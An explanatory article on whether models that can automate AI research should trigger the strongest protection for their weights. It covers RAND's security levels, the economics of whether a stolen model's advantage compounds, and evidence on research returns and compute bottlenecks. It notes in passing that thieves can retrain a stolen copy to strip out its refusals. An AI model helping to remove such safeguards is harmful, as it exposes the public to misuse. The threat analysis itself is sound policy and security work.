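# Whether models that can automate AI research should set the threshold for the strongest weight security

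## Model weights, security levels and automated AI research

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, so the companies that build the most capable models protect their weights, and several have adopted policies that tie the level of security to what a model can do. These policies cover dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons or breaking into computer systems. The ability to do AI research is another possible basis for requiring stronger security. Someone who steals a model with that ability can use it to help build better models, so the benefit of the theft might grow over the years, whereas most stolen technology gives less of an advantage as others catch up. The debate over whether this difference justifies reserving the strongest security for models that can automate AI research draws on computer security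 and the economics of innovation.

### Why one copy is enough

Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. A leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage.

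Almost everything expensive about a model goes into producing that file. The American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the developers also needed the data and research methods that made those training runs work. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated at the time that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. Besides the weights, according to RAND, the thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and an outsider may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

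Anyone who obtains one complete copy of the weights has the full value of the model and can make more copies. The developer still has the original, so it may not notice the theft. The size of the weights helps the defender, because a file of several terabytes is harder to move unnoticed than a design trick an engineer can remember. Most staff can also do their work through an interface that doesn't give them access to the weights. RAND chose to concentrate on weights partly because architecture and training data are harder to contain.

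Developers cannot recall a model's weights once someone else has a copy. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Hosting sites can remove the files, and Bengio and colleagues think that removal deters many casual users, but people who saved a copy can still run and share it. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can change the model for every customer at once, but it cannot change copies on other people's machines. A thief, unlike a publisher, may want to keep the copy private, which limits how many people get the model but also means that the developer may never learn of the theft.

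Safeguards against misuse also weaken when weights are stolen. A hosted model may be trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the company's filters and monitoring may catch what the training misses. The filters and monitoring run on the company's servers, so they do not protect a stolen copy. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but retraining on harmful examples can disable them, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still find it hard to measure how robust the newer countermeasures are. One of the more promising is to leave dangerous material out of the training data from the start, which they report can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. This is of little use here, because a company that wants its model to do AI research can hardly leave AI research out of the training data.

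As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND did count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and it pointed to press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of documented thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security specialists who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

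### RAND's five security levels

The debate uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It catalogues 38 ways an attacker might get at weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system at each level should withstand. The security measures for each level are chosen to stop that attacker.

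RAND classifies attackers by how many people and how much time and money they can put into an operation. The table follows RAND's definitions as reprinted in its later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Operations up to roughly this size | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
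| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, plus state resources | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
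| SL5 | The top such institutions in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus access and infrastructure that took decades to build | The most capable states, a handful of times |

Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, and RAND warned that employees are one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. SL4 addresses attacks by states. The top cyber-capable nations can carry out SL4-type operations more than a hundred times a year, so an AI company could face one without being any nation's highest priority. SL5 addresses attacks on a company that is a nation's highest priority.

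RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures a system would need. The lists are cumulative. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, and at SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach for any company and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Companies are still well short of it. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* relayed a Financial Times account of security reviews that rated Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of a five-level scale.

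RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", a caveat that people who cite the levels can easily overlook. A company could implement every measure on a list and still lose its weights because someone had left a less protected copy elsewhere. The experts also disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. "The strongest protection" means SL4 or SL5, so this disagreement affects any proposal to require it.

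RAND did not specify which models need which security level. Models that anyone can download need none, since guarding one copy would be pointless. For other models, companies have tried to decide using capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, is one such policy.

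### What automating AI research means

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) divides the sources of AI progress into hardware and software. Hardware means more and better chips. Software covers the data, algorithms, code and working methods used to build models. Together these determine a developer's software level, which is the capability it gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Software matters most for theft because a better model can be used immediately to develop its successor, while better chips must first be manufactured.

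This work can be automated to different degrees. At the lowest level, a programmer accepts a suggested line of code. At the next, staff describe a task and an AI system writes and tests the program. Chan and colleagues report that some research staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding. At a higher level, AI systems take on whole pieces of research. One experimental system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning venue. By Anthropic's own count, AI systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. At the highest level, a model replaces entire teams. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that Google had set its threshold at this level, assigning the highest security level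 in its framework to models that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities.

A *research-automating model* is one that can do most or all of the work of the researchers and engineers who improve AI. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to this, because a company whose AI systems write nearly every line may still depend on people to choose which ideas to test and to interpret surprising results.

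A model that can automate AI research produces better models, including some that are better at AI research. Other dangerous abilities have their effects outside AI. A model that is good at hacking produces break-ins, and one that knows virology might help someone produce a pathogen. Chan and colleagues describe the research loop in two steps. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at the work, and that workforce builds still better systems, which enlarge it again. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, the computing power now available to a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies employ thousands. A thief with far fewer chips could run only a far smaller workforce. Technology has had feedback loops before, since better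 chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, but this one may be new in how much of the work the product itself would do.

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could keep the loop from gathering speed. First, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Second, experiments need computing power and training needs data. Third, some tasks may resist automation. Fourth, some steps take time however clever the researcher is, especially training runs, which can last three months or more. Much of the literature focuses on the first friction and summarizes it as the returns to research effort, or *r*, which measures whether better AI researchers outpace diminishing returns. After full automation, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, holds steady if it is 1 and slows if it is below 1, provided that none of the other frictions limits progress first.

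The ability to do research also blurs a distinction that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw between stealing weights and stealing algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. They write that a leading model's weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability", but only that of one model. A thief who steals an insight needs enough chips, data and engineers to use it, but can then apply it to successive generations of models. The weights of a model that can automate research would give the thief both a model to run immediately and a source of new insights.

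### Should research automation set the threshold?

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post labelled as hastily written, Banerjee lists several motives for theft, including removing the safeguards in order to misuse the model, selling it to another state and releasing it on ideological grounds. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access, because the original developer could offer it more cheaply, and doubts the resale value of a stolen model if freely downloadable ones are only a couple of months behind. In this account, the most worthwhile target seems to be an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If such a model made its developer's research five times as fast, a lagging country that stole it might speed up its own research as much and leap ahead. Banerjee suggests that a model without that ability may not be as valuable to steal. The fivefold figure is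 hypothetical, and the example assumes that the thief can use the model as well as its developer does.

The crux is how long such a boost lasts. Suppose that a year after the theft, the thief's software level is twice what it would have been otherwise. If that ratio falls to 1.5 over the next few years, the gain is fading, even though the thief is still better off, and if it rises to 3, the gain is compounding. The harm to the victim from a compounding theft grows over time, and no later improvement in the victim's security undoes it.

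This reasoning leads to the proposal that a model's ability to automate AI research, rather than its skill at hacking or designing weapons, should trigger the strongest protection for its weights. Milder versions, which would give such models extra security without reserving the top level for them, already have support. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly high security levels for models with advanced machine-learning research abilities. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection, for certain tests and uses of automated research systems, partly to keep the weights from leaving.

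The stronger position is that research automation alone should decide when a company must be able to keep out a determined state. Its defenders have to show both that stealing a research-automating model yields a compounding gain and that this gain is worse than the harm a thief could do in the meantime with a stolen cyber or weapons model. Even if the gain from a stolen model fades, the thief can do permanent damage if one use is enough. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines, so a stolen model that helped to design a pathogen could cause its worst harm long before it went out of date.

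## When a stolen research model's gains fade and when they compound

Stealing a model that can automate AI research gives the thief a head start on the next round of research. Whether that head start grows or shrinks depends on how the pace of progress changes as AI software improves. Much of the recent work on automated AI research describes this relationship with a version of an equation that economists developed for innovation in general.

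### The growth equation

Let *A* be the software level and *L* the amount of research labour that goes into raising it, whether people or AI systems supply it. The growth rate of *A* is its increase per year divided by its current size. It depends on both quantities:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant *c* only sets the units. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the equation to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones.

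The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers get in each other's way. Two teams may pursue the same idea without knowing it, and large groups spend time on coordination. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 68 per cent if λ is 0.75. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of the software level halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

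As long as people do all the research, nothing in the equation makes *L* rise with *A*. A laboratory with a constant staff therefore progresses more and more slowly in proportional terms, and it has to keep hiring to hold its growth rate. Full automation changes this, because the researchers are themselves software. If better software makes a model cheaper to run, the same chips can run proportionally more copies of it. If better software instead makes training more efficient, the same chips produce a more capable model. In that case *L* rises in proportion to *A* only if each gain in capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues adopt but admit is questionable. Either way *L* becomes a constant times *A*, and the equation reduces to:

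growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of the software level now has two effects. It doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the ratio λ/β, so the threshold for *r* is 1. Chan and colleagues derive *r* in the same way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe growth below the threshold as "fizzling out" and growth exactly at the threshold as a knife-edge.

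Ord instead uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which appears when the equation describes the yearly increase in *A* rather than its growth rate. This exponent and the ratio λ/β pass 1 at the same point, but their values differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, for example, Ord's *r* is 1.25 and the ratio is 1.5.

### What a six-month jump is worth

Suppose a thief has as much computing power as its victim and already runs an older research-automating model of its own. A thief with fewer chips would gain less. The victim was at the thief's current software level six months ago. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between two AI powers. It calls this six-month delay the calendar lag and distinguishes it from the capability gap, the difference in level between the two sides at a given moment.

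By stealing the newer model, the thief moves to the point it would otherwise have reached six months later. With computing power constant, growth depends only on *A*, so the thief then follows the path it would have followed anyway, six months early. Its lead in time stays at six months, but the amount of capability that six months of progress adds varies.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a grantmaker's post about rich and poor countries, compares this to a bicycle race. Two riders thirty seconds apart on flat road stay the same distance apart. When the leader reaches a downhill stretch and speeds up, the distance between them grows, even though they are still thirty seconds apart and pedaling equally hard.

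The table illustrates how large the effect can be. It assumes an initial growth rate of 2 a year, which would double the software level about every four months if it held. That is close to the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use for recent software gains in training efficiency. The starting level is 1, λ is 0.75, and β is the only parameter that varies. The last three columns give the thief's software level as a multiple of what it would have been without the theft.

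| *r* | β | Software level after *t* years | At the theft | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | (1 − 0.5t)^(−4) | 3.2 | 16 | Formula no longer valid |
| 1 | 0.75 | e^(2t) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 1 | (1 + 0.5t)^4 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With *r* at 1.5, the theft raises the thief's growth rate from 2 to about 2.7 a year, so the gain compounds. With *r* at 0.75, the theft lowers the growth rate from 2 to 1.6, because the thief has skipped the easier discoveries and has only harder ones left. The gain fades, although the thief is still ahead after three years. With *r* at exactly 1, the advantage stays the same.

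The gain in the fading example fades only when it is measured as a ratio. The absolute difference between the two software levels grows from 1.4 at the theft to 4.3 after one year and 18 after three, in units of the starting level. The ratio falls because both levels are rising so fast. A ratio is the more sensible measure for research, since a developer with twice the software level gets twice the research labour from the same chips, but it is still a choice. Ord points out that AI progress has no natural scale and gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. Progress that looks exponential on the basic measure looks like a straight line on the rating scale.

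Even when AI systems do the research, the equation implies that a proportional gap between sides with equal computing power grows only when *r* is above 1. Some people who expect automated research to decide the competition between states make a stronger claim. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), proponents of what it calls the dominance doctrine believe that any gap between the leader and the rest could only grow once AI systems do the research.

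The same ratios measure what the victim loses. In the *r* = 1.5 example, the victim would have been 16 times ahead of the thief after a year without the theft, but the theft leaves the two level. If *r* is 0.75, the victim loses a lead that would have shrunk anyway.

Values of *r* slightly above and slightly below 1 give similar results for years. In the same example, setting β to 0.7 gives an *r* of 1.07, and the thief's advantage rises from 2.8 to 3.1 over the first year. Setting β to 0.8 gives an *r* of 0.94, and the advantage falls from 2.7 to 2.4. The two advantages diverge permanently in the long run, but a security policy that used 1 as a sharp cutoff would treat two nearly identical thefts very differently.

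Growing computing power makes everything happen sooner, but it does not change which kind of gain a theft produces, provided that the thief would have had the same chips either way. The six-month lead shrinks in calendar time because each later month contains more progress, while the ratio still rises if *r* is above 1 and falls if it is below. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. A follower that broke a pause agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it broke the agreement after two years of mutual pause, it would need less than six months, although the capability gap would be the same.

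### Theft before full automation

The ability to do research makes a stolen model's benefit last longer, even where that benefit does not compound. The comparison is with a thief whose research staff are all human and who steals better software that makes products but does no research. Tadepalli rewrites the growth equation to track *A* raised to the power β, and in that form the progress since a given date depends only on the research done since then. A constant human staff does the same research with or without the theft, so it adds the same amount to a higher starting point, and the head start becomes a shrinking part of the total. With β at 1, an initial growth rate of 2 and the same 2.4-fold head start as in the table, the advantage falls to 1.5-fold after one year and 1.2-fold after three. A thief with automated researchers and an *r* of 0.75 would still have advantages of 1.9-fold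 and 1.5-fold at those dates.

A more realistic thief may have no model that can automate research at the time of the theft. Stealing one lets it start automated research early, and its advantage can then grow for a while whatever the value of *r*. Suppose that software grows at a steady rate of 2 a year while people do the research, and that full automation immediately doubles the rate to 4, after which *r* is 0.75. A thief six months away from automating its own research steals a model that has just become able to do so. The theft immediately gives it an advantage of a factor of 2.7. The advantage peaks at 5.1 six months later, when the thief would have automated its research anyway, and falls to 2.4 over the following year.

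This makes it harder to judge a theft by its early results. A thief that pulls ahead quickly in the first months may only be getting the one-time benefit of automating earlier than it otherwise would have. A fading gain can also be large when it matters most, if the thief intends to use the advantage within a year.

### How long a gain can keep growing

The formula for *r* = 1.5 cannot hold for long, because it gives an infinite software level two years after the start, or after 18 months for the thief, who has jumped ahead. About five weeks before then, the thief's advantage would be around 1,300. These numbers are not forecasts. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested models of this kind on fields that grow by a few per cent a year, and that the models break down in the limit because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

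Ord traces the problem to the assumption that improvement is continuous, with every small gain feeding straight back into the research. In reality, AI systems have to design, train and deploy a successor before it can contribute anything. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Reaching an infinite level by some date would require infinitely many generations before that date, so the generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, growth can still accelerate, but the level stays finite at every date.

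Adding a generation time to the worked example makes the gain smaller, but the gain still grows after the theft. Suppose the thief starts using a new research model every three months, and growth in each quarter depends only on the model in use at the start of that quarter. With λ and β as before and *r* at 1.5, a six-month jump gives a factor of 2.9 at the theft and 8.2 a year later, compared with 3.2 and 16 without the generation time.

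Even with continuous improvement, accelerating growth does not have to reach infinity. Most models in this literature make the yearly increase in *A* proportional to some power of *A*, so any acceleration leads to an infinite level in finite time. Ord shows that if the growth rate instead rises with the logarithm of *A*, growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity at any date. This might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of AI researchers grew. A stolen lead would compound on such a path too, so the argument that a theft's benefits compound does not depend on the most dramatic version of an intelligence explosion.

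In the sequence Ord finds plausible, progress is at first exponential at a human pace. As AI systems take over the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Eventually the software level flattens out as it approaches a ceiling. A six-month jump along this path would give a thief a constant-factor gain at first, a rising one as the growth rate climbs, a much larger constant one once the rate settles, and almost none near the ceiling, which the thief would reach even without the theft.

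A compounding gain is therefore always temporary. Chan and colleagues also say that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI reaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The size of the thief's peak advantage may matter more to the victim than whether that advantage is growing or shrinking at any one time.

A gain that never compounds can also be very large. In Ord's example, automated research runs ten times as fast as human research but does not accelerate further. It would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year, so a six-month head start would equal five years of that progress.

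Measurements cannot fully settle which path AI is on, because they cover only past progress. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole curve, including software levels that nobody has reached. Ord would still count returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion, but would also want to know how the returns have been changing and how far the generation time can fall. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a feedback loop strong enough to sustain acceleration at one time may weaken later.

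### What the equation leaves out

The simple equation assumes that AI systems do all the research. In Tadepalli's model they do only some of the tasks, and the tasks are complements, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. The tasks left to humans therefore limit total research, however many copies of the model are running. With the degree of complementarity Tadepalli uses, automating half of the tasks allows at most about six times as much research as the human staff could do alone, and automating 90 per cent allows at most about 370 times as much. A thief whose stolen model can automate only some of the tasks depends on its own human researchers for the rest.

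When automation is partial, growth accelerates only if AI systems take over the remaining tasks fast enough and also get cheaper to run fast enough. If they only got cheaper, the tasks still done by humans would limit progress. Taking on more tasks without getting cheaper would spread the same chips over more work, leaving less computing power for each task. A stolen model that seems able to do nearly everything could therefore still give a fading gain if running costs then fell too slowly.

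Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of chips for experiments could also weaken the feedback loop. If better researchers are of little use without more experiments, and the thief has a fixed stock of chips, the stolen model may spend much of its time waiting for chips. This limit would not be apparent from the value of *r* alone.

The equation also treats each side as working alone. But a developer that is behind learns from the one ahead, and would have done so without the theft. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which applies similar mathematics to national economies, considers copying the strongest objection to the idea that an accelerating leader must pull away. One of its examples is OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The announcement included a graph of how performance rose with the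 computing power spent on answers, and Forethought argues that this alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

Copying from the leader makes a theft's benefit fade faster, because a thief that has closed most of the gap has less left to learn. In Gan's calibration, which comes from an illustrative scenario rather than from data, a follower closes 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month through such copying. At that rate, copying alone would halve the theft's effect on the thief's capability in about six and a half months. The gain would compound only if the stolen model's extra research outweighed this effect. A victim that guarded its methods closely would slow the copying, which would make each successful theft more valuable.

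Gains might also compound without automated research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report about competition between economic blocs, distinguishes a temporary first-mover advantage from one that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up. In the report's simulations, an advantage can reinforce itself through accelerating AI research, but also through wide use of AI, which can produce experience that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware. A state that used a stolen model across its economy might benefit from both, even if the model could do no research. However, it would have to use the model openly and on a large scale, which is difficult if it wants to keep the theft secret.

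## The evidence on whether automated AI research compounds

No developer has fully automated its research, so nobody has seen how the growth rate behaves afterwards. Researchers estimate *r* from years in which people did nearly all the work, and look for other factors that might slow automated research. The estimates lean towards acceleration, but they are imprecise, and some of the proposed corrections are large enough to reverse that conclusion.

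### Estimating *r* from past progress

The usual method of estimating *r* assumes that software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew. If so, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the growth equation, λ times the growth rate of research effort then equals β times the growth rate of the software level, so *r*, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of the software level divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the software level quadruples every time research effort doubles, *r* is 2.

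Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the method to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, a post for the research organisation Epoch AI. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. For the software level, they used existing estimates of how fast each field had cut the computing power needed for a given performance. Those estimates give only each field's average growth rate, not yearly figures, so they used a statistical technique that produces a range of plausible values for *r*.

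The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and language models have the highest. Chan and colleagues give wide 90 per cent ranges. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold of 1. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, where automated research would slow down.

Chan and colleagues used these results to project how quickly progress might speed up after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of the software level takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as today. The projection holds only if *r* stays at these levels and nothing else limits research. It also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate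 jump from adding millions of AI researchers.

The figure of 17 months is less certain than the claim that progress would accelerate. It rests on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, even though researchers normally get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill consider values above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data cannot be used to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the estimate of their ratio, *r*, is more reliable. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.75, progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 30 months.

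Paper counts miss research that crosses from one field to another. For example, many language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, and this idea draws heavily on computer vision research. A count of language papers leaves that research out, but adding every computer vision paper would include many that have nothing to do with language. On the output side, the method assumes a constant rate of progress, but Ho and Whitfill suspect that models trained to reason at length may have sped progress up.

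Chan and colleagues add reasons why the estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from having more chips, which would make the true *r* lower. Most estimates also ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to work with, and including these could raise *r*. Finally, the estimates measure only training efficiency, and nobody knows whether *r* is similar for the efficiency of running models.

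Ho and Whitfill also estimated research effort from OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025, instead of from counts of papers. Each year, staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold and computing power about 3.7-fold, while the software level roughly tripled. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight and staff one third, in line with OpenAI's research spending. This gives an *r* of about 0.96. The calculation leaves out the academic research that OpenAI drew on, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI itself, so including it would raise *r*. Still, a reasonable change in how to measure research effort moves *r* from well above the threshold to just below it.

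### Chips for experiments

Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and the stock of chips would not grow with an automated workforce. Ho and Whitfill show that if computing power accounts for two thirds of what goes into research, multiplying the AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would bring only a third of the benefit. Every estimate of *r* would then fall by a factor of three, to about 0.4 to 0.6 across the three fields.

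That correction assumes an intermediate case, in which a shortage of chips slows research but never stops it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing power per employee, σ is 2.

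When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. When σ is below 1, the stock of chips caps effective research, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could have set off an intelligence explosion.

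The study uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. It analyses the data using two models of what an experiment requires. The raw-compute model treats all research computing power alike. The frontier-experiments model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest AI models, so each experiment needs more computing power as those AI models grow.

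| Data and method | σ in the raw-compute model | σ in the frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different way of pricing computing power | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The answers conflict because computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies used far more computing power per employee, which looks like substitution. But they also spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as the relative price of near-frontier experiments rose, which suggests that extra staff could not replace them. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing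 without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. They note that if the raw-compute model were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it did. But the frontier-experiments model depends more heavily on their weakest data. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. A wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change over time could distort both columns of the table.

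The raw-compute result is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but pricing computing power differently lowers σ from above 1 to 0.89.

Better software might relieve the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If useful experiments could stay the same size, doubling the software level would give a developer twice as many experiments along with twice as many AI researchers, and a low σ would no longer prevent acceleration. In the frontier-experiments model this does not help, because the same efficiency gains also raise the effective scale of the leading models, and experiments have to grow with them. The disagreement is therefore about how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, but think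 the question needs more data.

### Improvements that need scale

Many software improvements may depend on large amounts of computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates, according to Cunningham and colleagues, that better algorithms for the main phase of training multiplied efficiency by 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models, but by only 1.5 a year at small scale. Efficiency doubles about every nine months at the first rate and takes more than twice as long at the second. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for example, brings large gains when there is a lot of computing power and relatively small ones when there is little.

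Since *r* is a ratio of growth rates, using the small-scale rate instead of the frontier rate would cut an estimate of *r* by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a model's capability only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit them. A developer whose training runs stopped growing would then improve for a while and eventually stall, even if its AI researchers kept inventing better algorithms for larger runs.

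They also suggest, more hopefully, that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for anything else. AI systems with a fixed number of chips could search for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past data cannot show how much these systems would find, because the leading developers never had to look for such methods.

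### Tasks, data and time

The limit that human tasks impose in Tadepalli's model can already be seen in practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of the time waiting for human input.

Tasks that resist automation need not prevent acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress or automation in one makes research in the others more productive. In the model, higher economic output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years, because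 the combined feedback was stronger than diminishing returns. Tasks that resist automation did not overturn this result as long as automation advanced fast enough.

This is weaker support for compounding from software alone than it may seem, because the simulation includes feedback from other sectors and from economic growth. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* considers each source of feedback separately and estimates the chance that it could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for producing more chips. Software is the most relevant of the three to a theft. Chan and colleagues also note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how tightly they would constrain progress.

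Uneven automation could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they eliminate the computing power that process needs, overall efficiency only doubles. Other improvements have a ceiling. Low-level chip code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for instance, can only get twice as fast. A thief who stole a model at the start of a spurt might see their advantage grow quickly and then stop.

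Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have worked around this shortage by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This partly works for AI research too, since an AI system can change a training method, run it and measure the result. Biology depends more on slow and costly evidence from the physical world. Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if most of it did, though they add that AI systems might also learn to improve the data.

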